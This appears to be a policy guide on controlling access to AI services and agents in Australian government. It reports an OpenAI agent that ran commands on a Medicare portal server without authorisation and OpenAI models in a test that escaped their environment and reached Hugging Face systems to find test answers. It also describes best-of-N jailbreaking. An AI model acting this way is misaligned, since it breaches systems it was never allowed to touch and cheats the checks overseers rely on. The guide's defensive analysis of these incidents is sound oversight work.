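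Creating 40 identities takes little work if the department automatically generates each agent's identity and register entry when it deploys the agent. Logging is harder to keep manageable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that agents produce very large, repetitive logs and can work faster than people can monitor them. They recommend storage-efficient logging and automated analysis alongside human review.

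The guide also recommends monitoring an agent's internal reasoning, but ISM-2159 covers only tool calls, external requests and outputs. A small agency could start with the narrower ISM requirement and keep fuller records for agents that can change data. That would cost less and still preserve the evidence most likely to matter in an investigation.

### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI had asked the internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare,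 before turning to the Medicare portal.

OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting interface, without an account or password. The model read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

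It took three months for the news to reach the prime minister's office:

| Date in 2026, Australian Eastern Standard Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal at about 4–5am, when it is still 18 June in the United States |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for security tip-offs from the public |
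| 11 September | Services Australia's security team sees the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the incident |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public a few days later. He said the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

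Some security researchers questioned whether this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived code from the website directed visitors to an entry point that required no sign-in, so the agent may have gone where the site sent it. But according to OpenAI's email, the agent also made a server carry out instructions and create a file, which goes beyond opening an unprotected page. The company had little reason to exaggerate what its own model did. In both accounts, the agent got in without signing in.

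In its rapid review, PM&C found that the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate. It also found that the government's processes worked well for malicious cyber attacks but were not designed to identify and respond to a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they did not consider its wider policy implications early.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. He said staff had thought of the Medicare portal breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Kwon said the company would now report such incidents immediately and intervene at once if it found agents capable of unauthorised actions.

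### Agents that belong to someone else

Even a complete agent register at Services Australia would not have listed OpenAI's agent, because the register covers the agents operating across an organisation's own systems. Under ISM-2133, only those agents get identities. An outside agent that finds an open entry point does not have to present an identity, so the sign-in service has no request to refuse.

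The controls that matter against an outside agent are mostly older ones for internet-facing software. ISM-1817 requires authentication and authorisation when a program requests non-public data over the internet. ISM-1240 requires software to validate and sanitise everything it receives from the internet, which makes it harder to hide instructions to a server in that input. ISM-1910 requires central logging of requests for non-public data, which gives the agency a chance to detect an intruder before someone else notifies it. PM&C also recommends reducing legacy technology and limiting the number of systems that face the internet.

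Another incident involving OpenAI shows that an outside agent may be a capable attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate's July statement describes a test in which OpenAI models left their intended environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The models then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to find the answers to the test. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity.

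The hypothetical department's 40 agents are outside agents to every other organisation. OpenAI's agent had an ordinary research task, and the company took almost eight weeks to record what the agent had done. The department should therefore restrict which outside systems its agents can reach, and have someone check promptly when an agent keeps trying after another organisation's system refuses it.

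## Access by the model vendor and the cloud operator

The hypothetical department issues every account that its staff, administrators and agents use. It issues none to the engineers who keep the cloud region running, or to the analysts who look for misuse of the model, yet some of these people may be able to read PROTECTED prompts. Outside staff have five main reasons to reach a deployment:

| Reason | What outside staff do | What they may see |
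|---|---|---|
| Support | Investigate a fault that the department has reported | Settings, error messages and sometimes the prompt that caused the fault |
| Maintenance | Repair and patch the machines behind the model service | Data in memory or storage, unless technical measures prevent it |
| Model updates | Install a new version or retire an old one | Usually no customer data, though the new version may behave differently |
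| Misuse monitoring | Run software that scans prompts and outputs for signs of attacks or fraud | Alerts |
| Human review | Read what the software has flagged | The full text of the flagged prompts and outputs |

The ISM's controls on service providers suit support and maintenance, which every outsourced system needs. The ISM's procurement chapter has no control specifically on misuse monitoring, although monitoring can expose far more text than maintenance does.

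### Support and maintenance

Under ISM-1073, a provider may access or administer an organisation's systems only if a contract between them allows it. A cloud operator may ask the model vendor to help with a difficult fault. If the organisation has a contract only with the operator, it should keep the vendor's engineers out of its systems until it also has a contract with the vendor that allows access.

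ISM-2124, new in September, limits a provider to the remote management tools, network addresses and time windows that the organisation has approved. Suppose the operator's engineer needs to repair a search index in the department's cloud account. The department approves one tool and one address for use on Tuesday from 7pm to 9pm, so an attacker who steals the engineer's credentials cannot use them on Wednesday morning. The Australian Signals Directorate treats these limits as additional safeguards, so the engineer must still have an individual account, use multi-factor authentication and have only the access the repair requires.

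A fixed access window is awkward in an emergency, so the department could name a duty officer who can open an extra one at any hour, after calling the provider back on a number agreed beforehand.

ISM-2125 requires the organisation to log all access by the provider in a form that the provider cannot change or delete, and to analyse the logs promptly. If the operator's engineer can administer the log store, the department needs to send a copy to a store that only its own staff control. The people who monitor the logs also need the list of approved tools, addresses and time windows, or they cannot tell a planned repair from a break-in.

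If a provider exceeds its authority, ISM-1576 treats this as a cyber security incident and requires immediate notification. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of support staff or platform engineers who access encryption keys without authorisation. The provider should then hand over all logs of those staff members' actions. ISM-0141 requires the contract to name a contact for incident reports, which would keep warnings out of a general mailbox.

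Some operators let the customer decide whether a support engineer can access its data. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google Cloud's Access Approval both work this way, with exceptions for emergencies and legal demands. Before relying on such a feature, a department should check that it covers the AI service as well as ordinary storage and virtual machines. The department should also ask whether the feature applies to staff who review usage for misuse, because it may cover only support staff.

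### What each service keeps for misuse monitoring

Misuse monitoring usually starts with a classifier, a program that scores prompts and outputs for signs of banned uses. The company may store the text so that other software can look for patterns over several weeks, and a person may read any text the software flags.

Terms vary by model as well as by company. The table compares the main services, using Microsoft documentation from July 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, OpenAI's data-control pages, two sets of Google Cloud terms, and Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic entries reflect the companies' terms as of November 2026.

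| Service | Text the company may keep | Who may read it | How a customer can limit this |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | Prompts and outputs selected for abuse monitoring | Authorised Microsoft employees | Apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which ends human review |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | All prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days | AWS staff, if a classifier flags the text | Zero retention for eligible customers until 31 December 2026 |
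| Most OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | Flagged prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days | AWS describes only automated analysis | Zero retention for eligible customers on request |
| Google Cloud, terms with an opt-out | Prompts, for up to 90 days | Authorised Google employees, if software flags the text | Ask to opt out of logging |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" terms | Prompts and responses | Authorised Google employees, if software flags the text | An opt-out may not be possible |
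| OpenAI's own API | Prompts and outputs, normally for up to 30 days | OpenAI staff | Apply for zero retention or modified monitoring |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 from Anthropic | All prompts and outputs, for at least 30 days | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers, if software flags the text | Temporary zero retention for eligible customers |

On Bedrock, the model vendor has less access to the data than the table might suggest, because AWS runs each vendor's models in accounts that the vendor cannot enter. Customers must also permit review before they can use Fable 5. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a request to Fable 5 fails if the customer's account allows no retention, and an organisation can set a policy that stops its own developers from changing this setting. The hypothetical department should set that policy, since the authorising officer ought to decide whether AWS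 staff may read PROTECTED prompts. Otherwise, a developer who wants the newest model could permit this with one command. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, works on Bedrock without any retention.

These terms can change within months. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have people review them. By October, AWS no longer supported that sharing and did the review itself. The change helped customers, but an authorising officer who had approved the service in June would have accepted review by Anthropic, not by AWS.

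The companies' documents also conflict in places. Anthropic applies its retention rule to Fable 5.2 on every platform, while AWS's November page lists only Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic gives 30 days as the minimum retention period, while AWS gives it as the maximum. AWS adds that its services may differ between regions, so a department using the Sydney region should get the terms for that region in writing.

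The Azure reviewers work on secured computers and need approval for each access, but that approval comes from their own team managers at Microsoft. Reviewers for deployments in the European Economic Area are located in that area, and an Australian department would have to ask for a comparable commitment. In Azure Government, a separate cloud for US agencies, Microsoft switched on only part of its abuse monitoring, which exposes less text to the operator but makes the agency responsible for detecting misuse.

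Using Claude through Microsoft can also involve a second company, Anthropic. According to an answer on the Microsoft Learn support forum that cites Microsoft's documentation, Anthropic processes the prompts and runs the model on infrastructure it manages, while Microsoft handles sign-in and billing. A department's assessment of Azure's OpenAI service therefore does not cover Claude.

Google Cloud's terms depend on how Google labels the model. Anthropic's models fall under the "Advanced AI" terms, but Google Cloud also has a "Google Frontier Models" label, so a department should ask which terms cover the version of Gemini it wants. Google Cloud does not encrypt its abuse-monitoring logs with the customer's own keys. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, customers must change several settings to reach zero retention, including opting out of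 abuse logging.

### Where the text goes

A vendor's retention terms give little information about where it stores or processes data. OpenAI's Australian region stores data in the country, but the model may process it elsewhere, so a department that needs processing in Australia cannot use it. Microsoft's "Global" and "DataZone" options keep stored data in the customer's chosen geography but may process prompts in other places.

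Bedrock has the opposite problem if requests overflow to another region, because AWS stores the retained text in the region that processed the request. A copy of a PROTECTED prompt could then stay in Singapore for up to 30 days.

### Access that the department cannot log

ISM-2124 and ISM-2125 are written for cases where the provider enters the customer's system. An AWS analyst who reads a flagged prompt in AWS's own store does not sign in to any system the department controls, so the department cannot restrict the analyst's network address or record what the analyst opened.

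On a narrow reading, the controls do not apply to the operator's store, because they cover access to "an organisation's systems" and the store is outside the system boundary. The department could then record full compliance while outsiders read its prompts. The Australian Signals Directorate says an organisation has the same obligations to protect data whether it uses a cloud service or its own, which is a good reason to reject that reading. It would be more accurate for the department to record that the controls cover only support visits, and to list misuse review as a separate risk for the authorising officer to accept or refuse.

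Contracts can replace part of what the department loses. ISM-1573 requires the contract to guarantee access to all logs relating to the organisation's data, which should include any record of who read a prompt. ISM-1571 adds a right to verify that the provider meets security requirements, and ISM-1738 requires the organisation to use that right regularly. A large cloud operator will probably be more willing to provide an independent assessor's report than to let a customer's staff inspect its review team, so the department should check whether the report covers that team.

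Before it signs, the department should settle:

- the purposes for which a person may read its prompts
- which company employs the readers, where they work and what clearances they hold
- how long flagged text remains, and in which region
- how soon the department learns that somebody has read it
- what happens if the provider changes these terms.

The first item also affects ISM-1576. If the contract lets staff read prompts "as needed for safety", hardly any reading will be unauthorised, so the provider will rarely have to notify the department. ISM-1804 supplies a remedy for the last item, a clause that lets the customer leave if the provider fails to meet its security requirements.

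A provider's log is weaker evidence than the department's own, but it is still useful. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its reviewers cannot suppress or alter the record of their access, and eligible customers can get access logs and use their own encryption keys. This protects against a dishonest reviewer, but less against a company that misunderstands its contract or wants to hide a mistake.

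### Misuse monitoring against confidentiality

Vendors want to keep prompts because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Software that checks each version and immediately discards it may never detect the campaign. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports a briefing at which OpenAI's Aleah Houze described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

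This argument also applies to government customers. An attacker with a stolen department account could use the model against someone else, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the attempted misuse the company has seen involved stolen business credentials. According to Axios, Anthropic expected to lose customers over the retention rule, so commercial interest alone does not explain the policy.

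Customers object that safety monitoring exposes their most sensitive text to people who have no right to see it. Many of the companies that Anthropic consulted work under rules about who may read particular material, such as legally privileged documents, and want their own trained staff to do any review. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also acknowledges that retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations. For a government, the stored prompts could also become a target. Thirty days of them could reveal to a foreign intelligence service what a department is worried about, even if the underlying files stay safe.

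Both vendors have since designed systems that separate automated monitoring from human reading. With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer either stores the conversation text or holds the keys to encrypted storage at OpenAI. Software examines related conversations together. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Its software sends flags to the customer's staff, and Anthropic does not require its own employees to review them.

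Competition has probably helped. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that The Wall Street Journal saw OpenAI's announcement as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers. OpenAI still reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. Its staff may then read flagged text in cases of severe risk.

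Customer-held storage is better for PROTECTED prompts. The department can log every read of its storage account, whether by a person or a system, which brings this access back under ISM-2125. It must still trust the vendor's monitoring software, and it needs security-cleared analysts with enough time to investigate the flags. If nobody reviews the flags, the prompts stay confidential but misuse is harder to detect.

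On Bedrock, AWS will end temporary zero retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 on 31 December 2026, and then keep all traffic for up to 30 days. Anthropic planned to make customer-held storage widely available in the northern autumn. If the hypothetical department cannot get customer-held storage by the deadline, it should move PROTECTED work to a model that permits zero retention or have the authorising officer decide again.

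### Australian Eyes Only data and foreign engineers

Some SECRET and TOP SECRET data carries an additional marking that limits access by nationality. AUSTEO stands for Australian Eyes Only, AGAO for Australian Government Access Only, and REL for Releasable To, followed by the countries whose nationals may see the data. The Australian Signals Directorate's rules for seconded foreign nationals (foreign government representatives on exchange or long-term postings) are less strict for AGAO data than for AUSTEO or REL data.

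| Control | Data | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| ISM-0409 | AUSTEO and REL | No foreign national may access the system unless effective controls keep the data from them |
| ISM-0411 | AGAO | The same rule, except for seconded foreign nationals |
| ISM-0446 | AUSTEO and REL | No foreign national may have privileged access |
| ISM-0447 | AGAO | The same rule, except for seconded foreign nationals |
| ISM-0078 | AUSTEO and AGAO | An Australian national working for or on behalf of the government must control the system at all times |
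| ISM-0854 | AUSTEO and AGAO | People may reach the data only from systems under the government's sole control, in facilities it has authorised |

These rules exclude most of the engineers who normally maintain a frontier model. An engineer who patches the model service or replaces its weights will usually have privileged access, and ISM-0446 allows no exception for technical safeguards or supervision. Australia recognises some foreign security clearances, but an American engineer with a recognised clearance is still a foreign national. A private company's engineer will not normally count as a seconded foreign national.

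The vendor could employ Australians for this work or train a government team to install its updates. A foreign engineer could still give advice by telephone, as long as nobody reads out an error message containing restricted data. The Australians would have to understand the advice well enough to reject a harmful command.

None of the six controls applies at PROTECTED. If the hypothetical department wants to exclude engineers or reviewers of a particular nationality, it has to write that restriction into its contract.

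### Microsoft's digital escorts

The US Defense Department had a similar rule that only US citizens or permanent residents could handle sensitive data. Microsoft found a way to keep using foreign engineers. *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Dudley and Burke, 2025), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reports that engineers in China told American "digital escorts" what to do on the department's cloud systems. The escorts had security clearances and were supposed to stop espionage and sabotage.

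Many of the escorts could not judge the instructions. Some were former military personnel who had little coding experience and were paid barely more than the minimum wage. A person who helped develop the arrangement told Dudley and Burke that if an engineer ran a harmful script under an innocent name such as "fix_servers.sh", the escorts would have no idea.

Microsoft said it had disclosed the programme, but senior Pentagon officials said they had not known of it. ProPublica obtained a security plan that Microsoft had submitted in 2025, and it did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China. An official who relied on that plan would have had no reason to ask about them. ProPublica also found a similar arrangement in GCC, Microsoft's cloud for other parts of the federal government.

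The rules tightened over the next five months:

- July 2025: Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for Pentagon cloud systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never have access, as ProPublica reported.
- August 2025: The department opened an investigation. It told ProPublica that escorted foreign engineers might still be an acceptable risk, depending partly on their country.
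- September 2025: New rules limited the work to people from "non-adversarial countries" and required escorts to be technically qualified in the system concerned. According to Dudley (2025), in *Pentagon Bans Tech Vendors From Using China-Based Personnel After ProPublica Investigation*, logs must identify both people, their countries of origin, the commands and any changed settings.
- December 2025: A new law banned direct or indirect access from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. ProPublica reported that Congress would also receive regular briefings on how well the controls worked.

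Summaries of the law differ on whom it covers. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes a ban on citizens of the listed countries, even when Americans supervise them. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) refers to people physically located in certain nations. A Chinese citizen working in Seattle would fall under the first description, and an American working in Shanghai under the second, so a vendor should check the statute before assigning either person.

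The September rule on escorts' qualifications covers a gap in the ISM's controls on providers. A department could approve the tool, address and time, log every command, and still miss an attack because nobody watching understood the commands. An Australian contract should require escorts who could do the work themselves and require the provider to disclose anyone who directs a session without signing in.

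### Cleared vendor staff on US classified networks

On a classified network, prompts cannot go to the vendor's usual monitoring team, and a vendor engineer needs a clearance to help. OpenAI supplied cleared staff under a January 2025 agreement to put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Cleared researchers would advise on safety and help review proposed uses. In February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, it described a broader role for cleared staff. Engineers with clearances would work alongside government staff, and cleared safety researchers would remain involved.

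In August 2025, Anthropic offered a separate product, the Claude Gov models, in classified environments on AWS (*Responsible AI that meets government needs*). During a dispute with the Pentagon in March 2026, the company told a court that its employees could not log in to military systems to change or disable the model, or see what military users typed. Updates needed approval from the government and its cloud provider.

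The OpenAI arrangement gives the customer expert help and lets the vendor see some of how people use its model. It also places employees with divided loyalties near classified work, since they answer to both the customer's security rules and the vendor's usage policies. Under the arrangement Anthropic described, the government has more control but must detect misuse itself. An Australian agency could use cleared vendor staff, as in the OpenAI arrangement, for SECRET work without a nationality marking. For AUSTEO data, staff with privileged access would also have to be Australian nationals.

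### Keeping customer staff away from model weights

If a closed model runs in the department's own building, the vendor has the same worry about outsiders, because an administrator there could copy the weights and sell them to a competitor or give them to a foreign state.

On Bedrock, the operator keeps the weights in its own accounts and customers only send requests. A vendor that ships weights to a customer's premises can protect them by encrypting the files and releasing the key only to a processor that proves it is running approved software. Specialised chips can then keep the weights encrypted in memory, so that the machine's administrators cannot read them. Google uses this approach, known as confidential computing, when it supplies Gemini on Nvidia hardware for customers' own data centres, including sites with no internet connection. Confidential computing also helps to hide prompts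 from people who maintain the hardware.

Limits on outgoing data help because weights are very large and answers are small. Suppose the weights occupy one terabyte, and the department's 3,000 staff each receive 20 answers of four kilobytes a day:

- daily answers: 3,000 × 20 × 4 kilobytes = 240 megabytes
- time to send one terabyte at that rate: about 4,170 days, or more than 11 years.

A limit on network traffic, set somewhat above the normal level, would make stealing the weights that way very slow. Agents need a higher limit because they move more data. No network limit stops somebody from removing a disk, so the vendor will still want encryption, locked equipment and a rule that two people must be present for maintenance.

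Many of the ISM's access controls help here too. The 25 administrators do not all need access to the model server, and ISM-1508 limits privileged access to what each person's duties require. Separate administrator accounts and central logs would help the vendor investigate a theft.

The department's administrators can log what enters and leaves a sealed model server but cannot fully inspect what happens inside, so an authorising officer would have to rely on the vendor's evidence and on tests of the server's behaviour. For AUSTEO or AGAO data, the government may also lack the "sole control" that ISM-0854 requires if the vendor can withhold the key that starts the model. The parties could avoid this by giving the key to an Australian government custodian, but the vendor would then have to trust its customer not to misuse the key.

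## Reviewing and removing access

Access often outlasts the need for it. An employee who needed the contracts store in March may have moved to another branch by June, and an app her team tried once may still be reading her calendar. Departments remove access when an event such as a resignation makes it unnecessary, and they review whatever access remains.

### Deadlines in the manual

The Australian Signals Directorate sets these deadlines in its chapter on system access:

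| When | What the department does | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The day a user's need for access ends | Removes or suspends the access | ISM-0430 |
| As soon as practicable after detecting malicious activity by a user | Removes or suspends the access | ISM-1591 |
| When nobody needs a credential any longer | Revokes it | ISM-2145 for user accounts, ISM-2146 for applications' static keys |
| After a credential reset, a suspected compromise or another loss of trust | Cancels active sessions and tokens | ISM-2148 |
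| After 45 days of inactivity | Disables the access | ISM-1404 for ordinary access, ISM-1648 for privileged |
| Every six months | Reviews OAuth consents and revokes unused apps and excessive permissions | ISM-2138 |
| Every 12 months | Revalidates privileged access or disables it | ISM-1647 |
| "Regularly" | Verifies the register of AI agents | ISM-2134 |
| No set interval | Records when it last reviewed each person's access | ISM-0407 |

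Most of these deadlines apply to agents as well as people. Until September 2026, ISM-0430 covered "personnel", but it now covers "users", so an agent should lose access on the day its project closes. The 45-day and 12-month limits also have no exemption for agents, so an agent with privileged access needs its own yearly revalidation.

ISM-0407 covers only human users. The required fields in the agent register don't include the date of an agent's last review, so the department should add that field itself.

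On 15 October 2026 ASD launched the Essentials, the successor to the Essential Eight, but told organisations to keep meeting their current obligations until regulators announce changes. Federal departments must therefore still meet the Level 2 limits on privileged access (ISM-1647 and ISM-1648).

### Ordinary users

The access chapter sets no fixed interval for reviewing ordinary users' access, and ISM-0407 does not specify how recent the last review should be. An employee's record could still be complete if her manager last reviewed her access in 2020.

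The other deadlines apply when people leave or stop using the system, so they don't cover someone who keeps using access she no longer needs. Suppose a procurement officer transfers to the communications branch but remains in the group that can read the contracts store. She uses the AI application every day, so her account never becomes idle, and the application can still search the contracts for her.

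ISM-0430 applies here because her need for the contracts ended when she transferred, but the department has to notice the transfer to act on it. A departure usually creates paperwork in the personnel system, while an internal move may be recorded only in an email between two managers. Without regular reviews, the department would also struggle to show an assessor that people's access still matches their duties (ISM-1852).

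A yearly access review by each person's manager would be a reasonable minimum, with another whenever somebody changes jobs. At SECRET and TOP SECRET, where a mistake would do more harm, a department might review access every six months.

### When somebody leaves

Disabling a person's main account does not necessarily remove all her access to an AI service. If the procurement officer resigns, the department should do all of the following on her last day:

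- disable her account in the sign-in service and any separate account in the AI application
- end her active sessions and cancel her tokens
- revoke her security key's registration and any personal API keys
- change the password of any shared account she used, as ISM-1590 requires
- remove third-party apps' access to her mailbox and files
- close any account that a model vendor gave her for restricted models
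- give her agents a new owner or disable them, and replace her wherever she approves agents' actions.

An employee's departure does not trigger ISM-2148, so a department that automated only what that control requires might cancel sessions after a password reset but not after a resignation. ISM-0430 covers this case, because a former employee with a live session still has access.

Contractors can be harder to track because their end dates may be in a procurement file instead of the personnel system. The department can set an expiry date when it creates each contractor's account. If somebody extends the contract but forgets to extend the account, the contractor will lose access and complain. If the contract ends early, nobody has the same incentive to report it, so the department needs to require contract managers to tell the access team.

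### A year in the hypothetical department

The table is based on 250 working days and staff turnover of 12 per cent. The department chose the intervals in the last two rows because the manual does not specify them.

| Task | Calculation | Per year | Typical month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove departing staff | 12% of 3,000 | 360 | 30 |
| Review OAuth consents | 30 apps × 2 | 60 | 5 |
| Revalidate administrators | 25 × 1 | 25 | 2, with 3 in one month |
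| Scan for credentials stored unprotected (ISM-1875) | Monthly | 12 | 1 |
| Check agents against the register | 40 agents × 4 | 160 | 13 or 14 |
| Review ordinary staff | 3,000 × 1 | 3,000 | 250 |

The manual sets the timing of only 457 of these 3,617 tasks, or about one in eight. The timing of the rest depends on the department's own policy, so the department needs to write that policy down.

About 1.4 employees leave the department each working day. If the department took an average of ten working days to remove each account, about 14 former employees would have live accounts at any time (1.44 × 10). Removing accounts on the same day would bring that number close to zero, but only if somebody can do the work every day, including when the usual person is on leave.

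Revalidations are better spread over the year. If all 25 administrators were due for revalidation on 1 July and the reviewer was ill, they could all lose privileged access at once. Twelve months is the maximum interval, so the department can revalidate each person in the eleventh month and have time to resolve doubts. The 25 are people rather than accounts, and the reviewer should examine every privileged account each person holds.

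A reviewer can check app consents on a six-month cycle, covering five apps each month. The reviewer should compare each app's permissions with its recent activity. If a calendar app has permission to read documents but has never opened one, the reviewer can remove that permission without affecting users.

### An agent that runs every 90 days

The 45-day limit suits people, because someone who has not signed in for six weeks is probably on long leave or no longer needs the system. An agent can be idle for much longer and still be useful. Suppose one of the department's 40 agents compiles a grants report every 90 days. If the department follows ISM-1404, it will disable the agent halfway between runs, and the next report will fail.

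| Choice | Days the identity is live each year | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt the agent from the limit | 365 | A thief could use an identity that nobody is watching |
| Let its access lapse after 45 days and restore it for the next run | About 180 | Somebody must remember to restore it |
| Enable it only on the day of each run | About 4 | The department must schedule and test the change |
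| Run it every 30 days | 365 | The extra reports may be of no use |

For most tasks, the best choice is to enable the agent only when it runs. Before each run, its owner can confirm that the department still wants the report, which adds a short review four times a year. If the owner has left, nobody confirms and the agent stays off.

The worst solution is a "heartbeat", a sign-in every few weeks only to reset the inactivity counter. It meets the wording of ISM-1404 but defeats its purpose, because an abandoned agent could keep its access for years. Some platforms may accidentally create the same problem by renewing the tokens of idle agents. The department should therefore measure an agent's inactivity from its last tool call, not its last sign-in.

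An exemption may be justified for an agent that has to respond to rare emergencies. The authorising officer could accept the risk if the agent has few permissions and any unexpected use alerts an analyst. The officer has less discretion if the agent has privileged access, because ISM-1648 is part of the Essential Eight. A department can use a compensating control in place of an Essential Eight requirement, but ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) specifies that the control must provide equivalent protection.

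An employee can also exceed the 45-day inactivity limit by not opening the AI application for two months, even if she uses email daily, because ISM-1404 covers access to each system and its resources. The department should disable only her access to the application, and can then give the licence to someone else.

### What an AI review adds

An ordinary review checks who holds an account, what the account can reach and whether the holder still needs it. With AI, the risk can grow even if none of these changes.

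AGENT-017 is the invented procurement agent that lists expiring contracts. Six months after its approval, its account is active, its access is still read-only and the procurement branch still uses the list. A reviewer who checks only those points would approve it, even if during those months the vendor had replaced the model, a developer had added a tool for creating calendar invitations, another team had moved its files on legal disputes into the contracts store, and the director who owned the agent had resigned.

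| Change | Why it matters | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The agent may use its existing tools in new ways | Compare the version with the one on record and confirm that somebody has retested the agent |
| New tool | An invitation can carry text to an outside address | Check who approved the tool and whether the task needs it |
| Wider data connection | The agent can now read legal advice, although its permission still says "contracts store" | Look at what the store contains, as well as its name |
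| Departed owner | Nobody can confirm the purpose or answer for the agent's mistakes | Appoint a new owner or disable the agent |

If agents' owners leave at the same rate as other staff, about five of the 40 agents will lose their owner each year (40 × 12%). With only an annual check, an agent could go without an owner for almost 12 months. The leaving checklist should catch most of these cases on the day the owner leaves, and the quarterly check is for the ones it misses.

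Connecting a new file store to the chat application affects all 3,000 staff at once, so the department should review the connection before switching it on instead of waiting for each person's yearly review.

No single reviewer is likely to know enough to judge an agent's access, so the review should require answers from both the agent's owner and the platform team. The owner can say whether the branch still needs the agent's work, and the platform team can explain its permissions. The owner may not understand those permissions, however, and the platform team may not know why the agent has them. Neither should have the final say on access they use themselves.

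### Signs of a nominal review

A department can complete every review on its calendar and still learn very little. These signs suggest that reviewers are only signing a form:

- Reviewers approve everything. In a department with 360 departures a year and many internal moves, several rounds without a single removal would be surprising.
- A manager approves 200 people in three minutes.
- The list gives names but not permissions, so the reviewer cannot judge whether anyone has too much access.
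- The list comes from the register or the personnel system instead of the live accounts. An unauthorised agent will not be on it.
- Administrators review their own access or activity.
- The department keeps the completion date but not the decisions or reasons.
- Reviewers mark accounts for removal, but the accounts still work a month later.
- Nearly all the last-review dates fall in the week before an assessment.

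Managers are most likely to approve access without checking it in the yearly review of 3,000 staff, because they get long lists and see little risk in approving them. Shorter lists would help, so the department could show each manager only sensitive permissions, unused ones and those that differ from the rest of the team's. It could also add a few dummy accounts with obviously excessive access and see how many reviewers remove them.

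Software can check every departure because the check requires no judgement. The department can compare each person's last day with when their account closed, and investigate every case where the account closed later. It should also check whether anyone used the account in between.

### What auditors found

The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examines access to important IT systems when it audits the accounts of federal bodies. Its *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities* (25 June 2026) covers 27 of the largest bodies and contains 86 findings, 61 of them on IT controls. The largest group of these, with 39 findings, concerns IT security, where ANAO still wants agencies to improve how they provide, review and monitor access.

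The Attorney-General's Department failed to meet ISM-0430. ANAO found that the department was not removing former employees' access promptly, and that its written procedure for checking whether they still had access was not effective at catching access that had been missed. Some people had used the department's finance system after their employment ended. ANAO asked the department to investigate what they had done, and raised its rating of the problem from minor to moderate.

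In the 2023–24 audit, auditors found a weakness in how the Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water monitored what privileged users did in its finance system. The department had not kept evidence of its reviews or finalised a policy, and some reviewers posed a "self-review risk", meaning they might be checking their own work. The finding was still open in June 2026, although the department told ANAO that it had introduced a new process.

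IT security findings fell from 52 to 39 in a year, mainly because agencies acted on earlier recommendations. The Department of Social Services introduced logging and monitoring of privileged users, and ANAO downgraded that finding from moderate to minor. However, 85 per cent of all the findings in the June report were carried over from earlier years. The previous year's edition of ANAO's *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities* had also named removing access on termination as a weakness.

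These audits are good evidence because the auditors themselves test agencies' controls, but they cover only systems that matter to the financial statements. A department with a well-run finance system could pass despite neglecting an AI application. Neglect is more likely in AI applications than in finance systems, because auditors have examined finance systems for years and many AI services are new.

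In three of the four findings on IT governance, agencies had received assurance reports on an outside provider's controls but had not properly reviewed them or acted on the risks. A department that relies on a cloud operator's report about access by the operator's staff could easily make the same mistake.

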